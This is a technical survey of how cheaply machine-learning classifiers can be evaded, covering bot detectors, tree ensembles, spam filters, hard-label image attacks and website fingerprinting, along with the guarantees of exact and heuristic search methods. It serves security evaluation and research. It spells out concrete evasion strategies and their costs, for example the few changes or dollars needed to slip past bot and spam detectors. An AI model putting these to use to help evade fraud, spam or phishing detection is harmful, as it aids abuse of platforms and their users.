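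On average, 2.2 changes were enough to evade the classifier, and 3.9 were enough to make it at least 75 per cent confident that the account was human. In one case, the operator only had to stop using one app and raise the number of favourites by one bucket.

A gap as large as the 26-fold one mentioned earlier between c* and the continuous L_1 distance is to be expected for an account right beside the boundary, because its continuous distance is almost zero but its operator still has to make at least one whole change. The typical gap is much smaller. The average continuous distance was 2.18, and 2.2 changes have an L_1 cost of 4.4, about twice as much.

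For the 75 per cent target, the paper reports a maximum ratio of 486, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. A ratio that large requires a continuous distance close to zero, but an account that starts below 50 per cent is far from 75. The comparison may have included accounts that started just short of the target.

### Speed and accuracy of the searches

A* explored up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search, though it sometimes took longer because it had to compute the estimates. With a weight of 5, the running time fell by three orders of magnitude.

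All three norms that the researchers tried gave admissible estimates, but only L_1 helped much:

| Norm | Price of one change | Average estimate | Estimate in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| L_2 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| L_infinity | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

Estimating that 0.06 changes remain hardly affects the ranking, so A* has to explore nearly every account that takes a given number of changes to reach before it moves on to those that take one more. Rounding the estimates up to whole changes would help a little, and they would still be admissible because nobody can make part of a change.

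Here too, the results were better than the guarantees. With weights up to 10, weighted A* always found the minimum cost for basic evasion. For the 75 per cent target, a few of its answers cost more, but none cost more than 1.2 times the minimum.

Hill climbing did just as well, although it has no guarantee. It suits this setting because the classifier is linear and every change has the same cost, so taking the largest drop in score at each step can go wrong only when a large drop is two or more buckets away. Choosing changes almost at random did much worse, with costs up to 11 times the minimum. Kireev and colleagues, who gave each change its own cost, found that keeping 10 or 100 candidates instead of one did not noticeably raise their greedy attack's success rate. Kulynych and colleagues could be confident in hill climbing only because they had exact minima to compare it with.

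A minimal evasion is also specific to one classifier, because an input that barely crosses that classifier's decision boundary often doesn't cross another's. Kulynych and colleagues tested their evasions on four other models trained on the same data. The basic evasions fooled these models in 38 to 74 per cent of cases, and evasions that reached 75 per cent confidence fooled them in 84 to 100 per cent.

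### The same accounts in dollars

The researchers then limited the attacker to changes that online services sell. The operator could buy posts, replies, likes and retweets but could not remove any, and each change had a dollar price. Uniform-cost search gave these minimum costs:

| Target | Accounts that can evade | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classified as human | 70% | $0.02 | $35.70 | $281.60 |
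| at least 75% confidence | 19% | $3.80 | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The means leave out accounts with no evasion in the graph, and this exclusion explains why the harder target has the lower maximum. A stricter target can't reduce the cost for any one account, so the account that needed $281.60 for basic evasion must have been unable to reach 75 per cent. Only about eight of the 41 accounts (19 per cent) met the stricter target, too few for a reliable mean. If accounts that cannot evade are given an infinite cost, the median c* for the stricter target is infinite.

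The accounts that could not evade were mostly those the classifier had flagged with more than about 80 per cent confidence. That result depends heavily on which changes are allowed, because every account could evade when the operator could alter any feature. The lowest cost was $0.02, less than the price of a single like, which shows how much the costs depend on how the graph prices a change in an average.

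### What the guarantee requires

Uniform-cost search finds the cheapest valid input for any classifier, as long as the graph contains every change the attacker can make, each change is assigned the correct cost, and the search finishes. A* also requires a proven lower bound on the remaining cost.

That bound has to match the prices. In the priced bot example with the $2 bundle, the old estimate at the start is $5, which exceeds the c* of $4. A* still finds the cheapest input here, but the proof that it must do so no longer applies. For a linear score, the evaluator can fix the estimate by finding the lowest price per point among all permitted changes and multiplying it by the number of points still to remove. The bundle removes three points for $2, or about $0.67 a point, so the estimate becomes $3.33 and is admissible again. Kulynych and colleagues left an estimate for their dollar graph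 to later work, and this rule would supply one. But a single change with a very low price per point would make all the estimates low and the search slow.

For non-linear classifiers, they tried treating the score as linear around each input, which gives

estimate = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖_q.

This estimate can be too high. In the one-feature example where gradient descent went wrong, the estimate at x = 0 is 3, but c* is 1. The researchers tested the estimate on a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Every answer was minimal, but they knew this only because they checked with uniform-cost search. The result is encouraging for similar models but doesn't prove that their answers will be minimal too. Computing the gradients also took so long that the method saved no time until the weight was above 2.

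A verifier could supply a valid bound, but the search would need a new bound for every input it explores, and some verifiers take more than a minute per input. A single limit on how fast the score can change anywhere would be quicker to use. Dividing the score by that limit gives an admissible estimate, though a loose limit makes the estimate too small to be useful.

Focal search can use both kinds of estimate. *Probabilistic Focal Search* describes how it keeps the proven lower bound on c* and explores only inputs whose total is within a factor W of that bound, choosing among them by any rule. An evaluator could use the linearised estimate to choose the next input and the proven bound for the guarantee.

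Kulynych and colleagues point to parallel work that uses A* on image classifiers. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) computes upper and lower bounds on how far an image can change before its label might change.

### Exact evasion of tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "a < 2", and outputs the number at the leaf it reaches. A tree ensemble adds the outputs of many trees. Gradients are useless here, but an exact method can exploit the finite number of leaf combinations.

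Suppose a bot detector adds two trees and flags accounts with a score above 0. The first outputs 3 if a is below 2 and -1 otherwise. The second outputs 2 if b is below 4. If b is 4 or more, it outputs -1 when a is 0 and -4 when a is at least 1. The total scores are:

| | b below 4 | b at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 5 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 5 | -1 |
| a at least 2 | 1 | -5 |

The score is constant within each cell, so the attacker needs to consider only the nearest corner of each cell. The cheapest evasion is (1, 4), which takes five steps. Hill climbing by single steps can't determine which direction to take first, because a step in either direction leaves the score at 5.

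Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn this kind of problem into a mixed-integer program. In the example, let s_1, s_2 and s_3 be switches that are 1 when a ≥ 1, a ≥ 2 and b ≥ 4. The cost is then s_1 + s_2 + 4 × s_3. The constraints are

- s_2 ≤ s_1, since a can't be at least 2 without being at least 1
- exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and it agrees with the switches
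- the active leaves add up to 0 or less.

The solver sets s_1 and s_3 to 1 and s_2 to 0, which gives the account (1, 4). The program can measure cost with L_0, L_1, L_2 or L_infinity, or assign a separate cost to each feature changed. It can also enforce some validity rules, such as requiring that exactly one of several categories applies. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) adds that the method can minimise any linear cost, and that no adversarial example exists if the solver proves that the constraints cannot be satisfied.

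The general problem is NP-complete. Kantchelian and colleagues build one tree for each clause of a 3SAT formula. Each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and minus the number of clauses if it is false. One false clause therefore outweighs all the others, and the sum of the outputs is positive only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

Finding the exact minimum can be much easier for trained ensembles. The researchers trained several models to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and attacked 100 images that every model classified correctly. The solver found exact minima for an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees and for a random forest. Both had error rates of 0.25 per cent or less, but they were the easiest models to evade under all four distances.

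Their comparison gives exact minima for the trees, the linear classifiers and a model that combines linear classifiers. The figures for a neural network and a support vector machine are only upper bounds, because they come from heuristic attacks. The trees are certainly less robust than the other exactly solved models, but part of their gap to the neural network could be due to a weak attack on the network.

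The researchers then hardened the boosted trees by training them on more than 11 million images, each altered in up to 28 pixels. The solver had not found the exact minimum for the new model after a day, so they reported the best evasion it found within an hour. The hardened model seemed the most robust of all under L_0, but it was easier to evade than before under L_1, L_2 and L_infinity. The drop in robustness under those three norms is certain, because the upper bound for the new model is below the exact minimum for the old one. The solver might have found a smaller L_0 change with more time, so the gain under that norm is uncertain.

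### Bounds for larger ensembles

When the exact program takes too long, it may still be possible to compute a lower bound. In the two-tree example, suppose that a and b can each rise by at most 3. The second tree then always outputs 2, and the first outputs at least -1, so the score is at least 1 and no account within this budget evades. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) starts from similar bounds, using the leaf in each tree that most favours the attacker. These bounds can be too pessimistic, because leaves in different trees may require contradictory inputs, such as a below 1 and a at least 2. The method therefore merges trees in groups and discards the impossible combinations, which tightens the bound but takes more computation at each level.

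Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, use A* to search for the most extreme score an ensemble can produce within the budget. The search picks one leaf from each tree in turn and discards combinations that no input can produce. To estimate what the remaining trees can add, it sums the most extreme leaf value in each that is still compatible with the choices so far. This estimate is admissible because it never rules out a better combination. If the search stops early, it still gives upper and lower bounds on that score, and a weighted version finds concrete inputs sooner.

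These bounds apply to the score, not the attacker's cost. To bound c* from above and below, the evaluator has to repeat the search at different budgets, as with neural network verifiers.

### Greedy attacks with diminishing returns

Even a greedy attack has a guarantee under some conditions. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who may replace up to m words of a text to maximize the score of a chosen wrong label. Finding the best replacements is NP-hard in general.

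For any set of words S, let F(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by replacing only words in S. F is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a given word to S never raises F more after S has grown than before. If F is submodular, a greedy attack that adds the most helpful word each time achieves at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible rise in score.

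Suppose the best m words would together raise the score by G. Because returns diminish, at each step adding one of those words would close at least 1/m of the remaining gap to that score, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After m choices, the gap is at most (1 - 1/m)^m × G, which is less than G/e.

This guarantee concerns the score under a budget, not the cost of evasion. If evasion requires a rise of 8 and the best m replacements would give 10, the greedy attack might reach only 6.3 and fail. But an evaluator can also use the guarantee to get a lower bound on c*, provided F is submodular. If the greedy attack raises the score by only 4, no choice of m words can raise it by more than 4 / 0.63, or about 6.3, so evasion must take more than m replacements.

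The same argument gives a weaker guarantee about cost. If k replacements are enough to evade, the greedy attack achieves at least 99 per cent of the required rise within about 4.6 × k replacements. The last 1 per cent could take many more.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks:

- a convolutional network whose windows of words do not overlap and whose final weights are never negative, with only those replacements allowed that don't lower the output of any filter
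- a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, with a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that rises ever more slowly.

The 63 per cent guarantee doesn't apply to the reported attacks, because the theorems don't cover either of the models attacked. One was an LSTM (a more elaborate recurrent network) with 512 hidden units. The other was a convolutional network that randomly switched off 5 per cent of its units even when classifying.

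On the convolutional network, the plain greedy attack also did worse than a variant that uses gradients to pick five words and then tries their replacements together. With up to 20 per cent of words replaced, the greedy attack's success rate was 28.4 per cent on news articles, 24.9 per cent on emails and 45.0 per cent on reviews, compared with 45.4, 45.3 and 55.9 per cent for the variant. Lei and colleagues suggest that the random switching hides the small effect of a single word. Diminishing returns would also not hold if some replacements worked only in combination, as when a bot operator has to buy posts and likes together.

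*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* criticises such conditions as artificial limits on the classifier and warns that greedy search can do arbitrarily badly when a classifier violates them even slightly. It replaces them with a submodularity ratio γ, which compares the sum of the gains from single changes with the gain from making those changes together. Greedy search is then guaranteed at least 1 - e^(-γ) of the best possible rise, which is 63 per cent when γ is 1, 39 per cent when it is 0.5 and less than 10 per cent when it is 0.1. The paper derives a lower bound on γ from how sharply the classifier's output curves, so an evaluator needs a proven bound on that curvature before quoting any of these percentages.

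## Guarantees for an attacker who can only query the classifier

The exact methods in the last two sections either need the classifier's parameters or run the classifier on almost every low-cost input. A spammer with a test account can only send messages and see which ones the filter blocks, and doesn't have time to try that many. A useful guarantee for this attacker has to limit both the number of queries and the cost of the resulting evasion.

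### Near-minimal evasion of linear classifiers

In Lowd and Meek's model, the attacker knows the features, the cost function, one flagged input and one input that passes, and can submit any input and see its label. A method succeeds if it always finds an evasion costing at most k times the minimum cost c*, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the space needed to write down the classifier and the two given inputs.

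No method can guarantee finding a low-cost adversarial example in few queries without assumptions about the classifier. Suppose there are n yes-or-no features and the classifier passes only two inputs, one low-cost and one high-cost. An attacker who starts with the high-cost one rules out only one input with each flagged query, and so may have to try nearly all 2^n inputs to find the low-cost one.

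For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of c*, for any ε above 0. Take the bot detector with score 5 - 2a - b, let a and b be any real numbers, and suppose that the operator doesn't know the weights but knows that (0, 0) is flagged and (4, 4) passes. The method has four steps:

1. Change the flagged account into the passing one, a feature at a time, until the label changes. Raising a to 4 is enough, so a affects the label.
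2. Use binary search on a to find the boundary, at a = 2.5.
3. Go back one unit, to (1.5, 0), and search for the amount of each other feature that changes the label. It takes two units of b, so b has half the weight of a.
4. Return to (0, 0) and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. If a and b cost the same, that feature is a, and another binary search gives an evasion costing about 2.5.

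Yes-or-no features are harder, because even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek prove this using the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. They use the numbers as the classifier's weights and the target as its threshold, then add a feature with a weight between 0 and 1. That feature can change the label only if some of the numbers add up exactly to the target.

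The attacker can still get within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost if every change costs the same. The algorithm starts from the passing input and removes any change that isn't needed to pass the classifier. It then looks for two changes that it can replace with one, and repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of changes.

Suppose the attacker has to lower the score by 10. Changes A and B lower it by 5 each, and C, D and E by 4 each. If the passing input uses C, D and E, the algorithm can't reduce the number of changes. With one removed, the total drop is only 8, and with two replaced by A or B, it is only 9. The algorithm therefore returns three changes, although A and B would be enough.

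It can't get stuck at more than twice the minimum. If m changes are enough to evade, the best of them provides at least 1/m of the required drop. Suppose the algorithm holds more than 2m changes and needs all of them. If every pair provided at least 1/m of the drop, m pairs would be enough and at least one change would be unnecessary. So some pair provides less than 1/m, and the algorithm can replace it with that best change. (The full proof also deals with changes that both evasions share.)

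Lowd and Meek tested a faster version on two linear spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Each run began with one spam message and one legitimate message, and adding or disguising a word cost one unit. They computed the true minimum cost from the filters' weights.

| Filter | Words the attacker can change | Median cost | Median cost ÷ minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
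| naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |

No evasion had a cost above 1.5 times the minimum, well inside the guaranteed factor of 2. However, the figures exclude 16 per cent of the naive Bayes runs and 28 per cent of the maximum entropy runs, in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the label. The attack also takes many queries for someone who has to send an email for each one, with the longest run taking about 6.5 million.

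### Bracketing the minimum without learning the classifier

The method for continuous features estimates every weight, which is more than the attacker needs. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) search directly for a low-cost evasion. They assume that either the flagged inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so do anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere.

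Suppose that the flagged set is convex and the cost is L_1. The inputs within cost C of the original form a diamond-shaped region with 2n corners, each of which changes one feature by C. If the classifier flags every corner, it flags the whole region, because the flagged set is convex, so c* is at least C. If any corner passes, c* is at most C. One round of at most 2n queries therefore raises the lower bound on c* or lowers the upper bound.

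Each round tries the geometric mean of the two bounds, which halves the gap on a logarithmic scale. For the real-valued bot detector, suppose the operator knows that c* is between 0.5 and 8:

| Cost tried | Result at the four corners | New bounds on c* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all flagged | 2 to 8 |
| 4 | (4, 0) passes | 2 to 4 |
| 2.83 | (2.83, 0) passes | 2 to 2.83 |
| 2.38 | all flagged | 2.38 to 2.83 |

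After four rounds and at most 16 queries, the operator has an evasion costing 2.83 and a proof that none costs less than 2.38. The true minimum, 2.5, is between them. To get within a factor of 1 + ε, the number of rounds has to be at least

log₂(log₂(upper bound ÷ lower bound) / log₂(1 + ε)).

For a factor of 1.2, this gives 3.9, so four rounds are enough. With the same starting bounds and 3,072 features, the four rounds would take at most 24,576 queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least n queries in the worst case.

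The search can succeed where an attack with full access to the classifier fails. For example, the one-feature classifier on which gradient descent failed flags everything between -1 and 3, a convex set. Gradient descent returned 3, but checking both sides at each cost would bracket the true minimum cost of 1.

The lower bound depends entirely on convexity. If the flagged set had a gap between the corners, the attacker could miss an evasion there, and in general neither class has to be convex for a neural network. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can submit any list of numbers, even one describing an account with 2.83 replies or a negative number of likes. They acknowledge that a real attacker has to submit real objects, may get unreliable answers and may face a classifier that changes during the attack.

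### Where efficient approximation fails

The same queries give looser bounds for other distances. Since the four points at cost 2.38 are flagged, the diamond between them is also flagged. The largest circle inside this diamond has radius 2.38/√2 ≈ 1.68, so the lower bound on the L_2 minimum is only 1.68. The upper bound is still 2.83, because (2.83, 0) changes a single feature and so has the same cost under L_2. With n features, the lower bound shrinks by a factor of √n for L_2 and n for L_infinity.

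Querying more directions fills out the region, but a high-dimensional ball bulges outward between any manageable number of points. The flagged set could end just beyond the points the attacker has tried, so an evasion could lie in any of these bulges. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the flagged set can be any convex set, getting within a factor k of the L_2 minimum can require at least

(k² / (k² - 1))^((n - 2)/2)

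queries, unless the starting bounds are already that close. For k = 2, this is about 1.3 million queries with 100 features and about 10^192 with 3,072. So no method can guarantee any fixed factor for L_2 with polynomially many queries. For L_infinity, they rule out every factor below 2. The search along single features achieves a factor of n, and they leave open what is possible in between.

These results concern the hardest convex sets. A linear classifier's flagged set is also convex, but an attacker who has estimated the classifier's weights can approximate the minimum L_2 or L_infinity cost using the closed form from the first section.

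If the passing set is the convex one, checking corners no longer works, because the diamond can touch the passing set between two corners. Nelson and colleagues instead adapt a randomised method. It samples points by a random walk through the passing set, cuts the set through their centre, and keeps the side that contains any lower-cost evasions. Each cut probably removes at least a third of the volume. After enough cuts, the method has either found an evasion within the cost being tried or shown that very probably none exists.

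This works for every L_p norm with p ≥ 1, but the number of queries grows roughly as n^5, where n is the number of features. For 3,072 features, n^5 is about 3 × 10^17, so a polynomial number of queries can still be far too many in practice.

### Attacks that search over directions

Hard-label attacks use only the label that an image classifier predicts. Recent ones do not assume convexity, and many of them search for a direction in which to change the image. Let g(v) be the distance from the original image to the nearest mislabelled one along direction v, and let c* be the lowest value of g over all directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Sign-OPT attack tests about 200 random directions near v to see which ones shorten the distance, combines the results into an estimated gradient of g, and uses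 it to adjust v.

When a function may have several local minima, the usual convergence proof for gradient descent guarantees only a stationary point, where the slope is zero. Suppose the one-feature classifier also receives a second feature, which it ignores. The distance to the boundary is 3 straight to the right and 3/cos θ at an angle θ to that direction. This distance has a local minimum at θ = 0, so the slope there is zero. A search that starts from any direction in the right half and takes small steps will converge to a distance of 3, even though the boundary to the left is closer and c* is 1.

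The convergence proof would still hold if the boundary on the right were much further away, so it doesn't limit how far the result can be above c*. The flagged set in this example is convex, so the corner search would still find the minimum on the left.

### Theorems about the direction of the gradient

Liu and colleagues prove a different kind of result, about how closely the direction found by the RayS attack matches the gradient of the classifier's loss, or the signs of that gradient, which the fast gradient method follows. RayS moves every pixel value by the same amount and chooses only whether each one goes up or down. It reverses the choice for a block of values, keeps the reversal if it brings the boundary closer, and then moves on to smaller blocks.

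Their theorem on random choices of sign gives the number of tries needed to reach a stated cosine similarity with the gradient. For CIFAR-10, a similarity of only 0.1 with 50 per cent probability takes about 1.5 × 10^13 tries, even with the most favourable value of an unspecified constant. (The paper prints 1.5^13, which is only about 195, but its formula gives the larger number.)

For the block search, they prove that the final direction's agreement with the gradient signs is at least

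(‖∇loss‖_1 / G) × (1 - e),

where G is an upper limit on the size of any component of the gradient. The term e adds up the errors from choosing a block other than the best one in each round, as a share of ‖∇loss‖_1. The theorem does not limit e, and if e reaches 1, it guarantees nothing.

Liu and colleagues then introduce their own attack, DPAttack, which chooses its starting direction from the image's frequency content and groups pixel values to suit that direction. Under assumptions about how gradients are distributed, they prove that the starting direction matches the gradient signs better than chance. They also prove that this grouping does at least as well on average as RayS's fixed blocks after any number of queries, and that it needs fewer queries to recover all the gradient signs if the starting direction fits the gradient well enough.

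None of these theorems compares the cost of the evasion with c*. Even if the attacker estimated every gradient sign correctly, the attack would only reproduce the fast gradient method, which can miss the nearest evasion.

The theorems are more relevant to speed. The researchers attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on 200 ImageNet photographs with an L_infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The strongest earlier attack in this test was ADBA, which builds on RayS.

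| Query limit | Success, ADBA | Success, DPAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

With a limit of 5,000 queries, DPAttack used a median of 39 and ADBA a median of 102. DPAttack's advantage is large when few queries are allowed but disappears as the limit rises. Against a network with adversarial training, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5 per cent of images within 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45 per cent, a difference of only seven images.

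DPAttack stops as soon as it finds an evasion within the budget. This task is much easier than the one in the spam experiments, where the attacker had to prove that its evasion's cost was near the minimum.

### A guaranteed probability of success

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* gives a guarantee about the probability that a random draw from a distribution of modified inputs evades the classifier. Liu and colleagues say the attacker can then use new draws without first testing them on the classifier. An ordinary hard-label attack gives no such guarantee about inputs the attacker hasn't tried.

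Such a guarantee does not limit the attacker's cost. In the one-feature example, every point drawn from the range between 3 and 4 evades the classifier, but each has a cost of at least three times c*.

Establishing the certificate also takes queries, because the attacker has to estimate the probability of evasion from a sample. To be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of draws evade, the attacker needs at least 66 draws, even if all of them evade (0.9^66 is just under 0.001). Finding a suitable distribution takes further queries.

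Liu and colleagues compared the certifiable attack with DPAttack on ImageNet, using the smaller network ResNet-18 and three defences. Blacklight flags suspiciously similar queries, while RAND-Pre and RAND-Post use random noise. Both attacks succeeded on every image, and Blacklight detected neither.

| Defence | Average queries, certifiable attack | Average queries, DPAttack | L_2 distance, certifiable attack | L_2 distance, DPAttack |
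|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 603 | 16 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| RAND-Pre | 603 | 29 | 32.2 | 28.2 |
| RAND-Post | 603 | 20 | 32.7 | 29.2 |

The certifiable attack needed 21 to 38 times as many queries as DPAttack, but the extra queries gave it a guarantee that DPAttack lacks. The comparison used only the version of the certifiable attack that locates its distribution by binary search. Another version, which uses a pretrained network to help find the distribution, could need a different number of queries.

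The distances in this comparison are probably far above the minimum for many images. In a separate test on ResNet-50 without these defences, DPAttack, with up to 5,000 queries, found evasions within an L_2 distance of 5 for about two-thirds of the images.

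## Using a cost figure in a security decision

People usually measure the cost of evasion to make a decision, such as whether to deploy a detector, which defence to buy or whether an attack would be profitable. An upper bound on c* supports some of the claims behind these decisions, and a lower bound supports others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An attacker can evade with this input for $X or less | one valid adversarial example at that cost |
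| An attacker can evade with most inputs for $X or less | such an example for well over half of a random sample |
| Evading with this input costs at least $X | a proven lower bound of $X |
| Defence A costs more to evade than defence B | a lower bound for A above an upper bound for B, or an attack whose error is known to be about the same for both |

One low-cost adversarial example proves a weakness, however crude the attack that found it. Failed attacks don't prove that a defence is secure, because they don't set a lower bound on the attacker's cost. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got past seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after earlier attacks on them had failed.

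Comparisons are easy to get wrong because an attack can do worse against one defence than another:

| | True minimum cost | Cost the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 4 | 5 |
| Defence B | 3 | 6 |

Both costs the attack found are correct upper bounds, but a buyer who compares them will choose B, the weaker defence. A proven lower bound of 3.5 for A and a better attack on B that finds a cost of 3.2 would show that A is stronger. The original attack would also have ranked them correctly if it had overstated both costs by the same percentage, instead of 25 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. Marro and Lombardi's pool of attacks had a small, consistent error on their networks, but an evaluator would have to check that this also holds for the defences being compared.

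When the attacker's budget is known, the share of inputs that can evade detection within it is more useful than the median cost. In the phishing study by Allagan and colleagues, the median cost of evading the gradient-boosted trees was 2. At that budget, 22 per cent of the detected sites could not evade, and at a budget of 4 only about 2 per cent could not. A greedy search limited to 50 queries found no evasion for 30 per cent of the detected sites at a budget of 2, which makes the detector look safer than it is.

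### Whether evasion pays

In the priced bot example, a unit of a costs $4 and a unit of b costs $1. Suppose an evaluator runs a greedy attack that returns (2, 1), which costs $9. The operator gains $8 from each account that passes, so the evaluator reports that evasion loses $1 per account and nobody will try it. But the operator can also pass with five units of b, which cost $5, and profit by $3 per account.

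To show that evasion is unprofitable, the evaluator must prove that c* is at least $8. Finding any evasion that costs less than $8 is enough to show that it is profitable. For example, (1, 3) costs $7, which is enough even though it isn't the cheapest evasion. If the evaluator knows only that c* is between $5 and $9, they can't tell whether evasion is profitable.

The attacker may also have fixed costs, which don't depend on the number of accounts. If it takes $300 of work to discover that b is the feature to buy, an operator who makes $3 per account breaks even after 100 accounts. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) cites Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable pattern, not optimising an adversarial example.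 A per-input cost omits fixed costs, so it is most informative about attackers who operate at scale.

### Three errors in a reported minimum

| Error | Effect on the reported cost | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| the attack misses cheaper evasions | too high | more search, or an exact method |
| the search allows invalid inputs | too low | rules that exclude them |
| the cost function isn't the attacker's | too high or too low | better information about the attacker |

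Rules about valid inputs can also be too strict. They then exclude evasions that a real attacker could use, so the reported cost is too high.

These errors can cancel out. For the whole-number bot detector with a cost of 1 per step, c* is 3, but allowing fractional changes lowers the minimum to 2.5. A heuristic attack that allows fractions and overshoots by 20 per cent will happen to report the correct value, 3. In general, a heuristic attack that returns an invalid input gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on c*, but an exact minimum over a set that is too large is still a lower bound.

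A better optimiser can't repair a wrong cost function, because it only finds the minimum of that function more accurately. Compare two bot detectors, with the same prices for a and b as before:

| Score | Fewest steps to evade | Lowest cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 - 2a - b | 3 | $5 |
| 5 - 3a - b/2 | 2 | $8 |

All four figures are exact. An evaluator can prove that the first detector takes more steps to evade, but evading it costs an operator $3 less than evading the second. An evaluator using a rough attack that minimised dollars would still have ranked the detectors correctly, even if the attack had found only the $7 evasion of the first.

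The exact minimum can mislead more than the rough one because readers may remember that it is proven and forget that it is measured in steps. When a rough attack uses the right cost function, its error has a known direction, and more computation can reduce it. Neither is true of an error in the cost function. In *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the related complaint that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern.

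A simple cost, such as the number of steps or an L_p distance, is still often the better choice for comparing attack algorithms or testing whether an attack finds the minimum it is designed to find. Anyone can check a proof about such a cost, and two research groups can compare their results without first agreeing on what a fake reply costs.

A proof under a simple cost can also give a lower bound in dollars if the evaluator knows the lowest price per unit. Evading the first detector takes at least three steps, and each costs at least $1, so c* is at least $3. This bound is sound, though well below the true $5. The conversion helps little when one cheap action changes many features, as with the Android apps, because the lowest price per unit is then close to zero. Using the proof in a decision about a real attacker therefore requires good evidence for that price.

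### An evader who wants an upper bound

An upper bound on the cost is enough for the web users whom Kulynych and colleagues wanted to protect, because it comes with a set of changes that fools the classifier. In website fingerprinting, someone who can watch a user's encrypted traffic, such as a censor, tries to infer which site the user is visiting from the number and direction of the packets. The user can send dummy packets to confuse the classifier, but each one uses bandwidth.

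The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Its features were the total numbers of incoming and outgoing packets and 100 points on the running packet count. The data were about 18,000 recordings of page visits over Tor, an anonymity network. Half were visits to 90 sites censored in China, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia, and half were to other popular sites. The classifier told the two groups apart with 97.8 per cent accuracy.

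Each change in the transformation graph adds one dummy packet, in either direction and anywhere in the recording, at a cost of 1. The graph doesn't allow removing packets because that would damage the page. The researchers could not use their admissible estimate because the features involve interpolation, so they used hill climbing on the classifier's score, which needs only queries to the classifier.

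They ran it on the 577 recordings that had fewer than 2,000 packets and that the classifier had assigned to the censored group. All 577 then evaded the classifier, with an average of 12 added packets and a maximum of 52. The recordings averaged 1,750 packets, so the typical overhead was about 0.7 per cent. Four existing defences added as many as 3,000 packets, and three of them succeeded in only 70 to 80 per cent of cases. The exception was BuFLO, which had the highest overhead.

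Hill climbing doesn't prove that the researchers' upper bound is tight, though they describe it that way. The missing proof hardly matters to the user, because a better search would save them at most a dozen packets on average, but it would matter to someone who wanted to claim that no defence can work with fewer packets.

The comparison with existing defences makes the new method look better than it is, because the method tailors its packets to one classifier by querying it repeatedly. The researchers did not test their modified recordings on other classifiers, including the deep-learning classifiers that were then state of the art. They expect results like those for the Twitter bots, where many of the basic evasions failed against other models. If so, a censor with a different classifier would still identify many of the visits. The search also starts from a complete recording, whereas a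 real user would have to add packets while the page was loading, without knowing which packets would come next.

### What real attackers do

An evaluator who sets prices and lists permitted changes needs some idea of how attackers work. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the inputs to a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to examine screenshots of websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples, then recorded how each page might have confused the detector. A page could use several methods:

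| Method | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| company name in a different style | 25 |
| blurred logo | 23 |
| cropping | 20 |
| company name left out | 16 |
| logo left out | 13 |
| different logo | 12 |
| stretched logo | 11 |

The less common methods included using background patterns and misspelling the words around the login form. None of the listed methods requires a gradient, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades.

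The researchers say they can't be certain that no attacker used gradients. They examined screenshots of pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would have missed the best gradient attacks, where the detector confidently accepts the page or the changes are too faint to see. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

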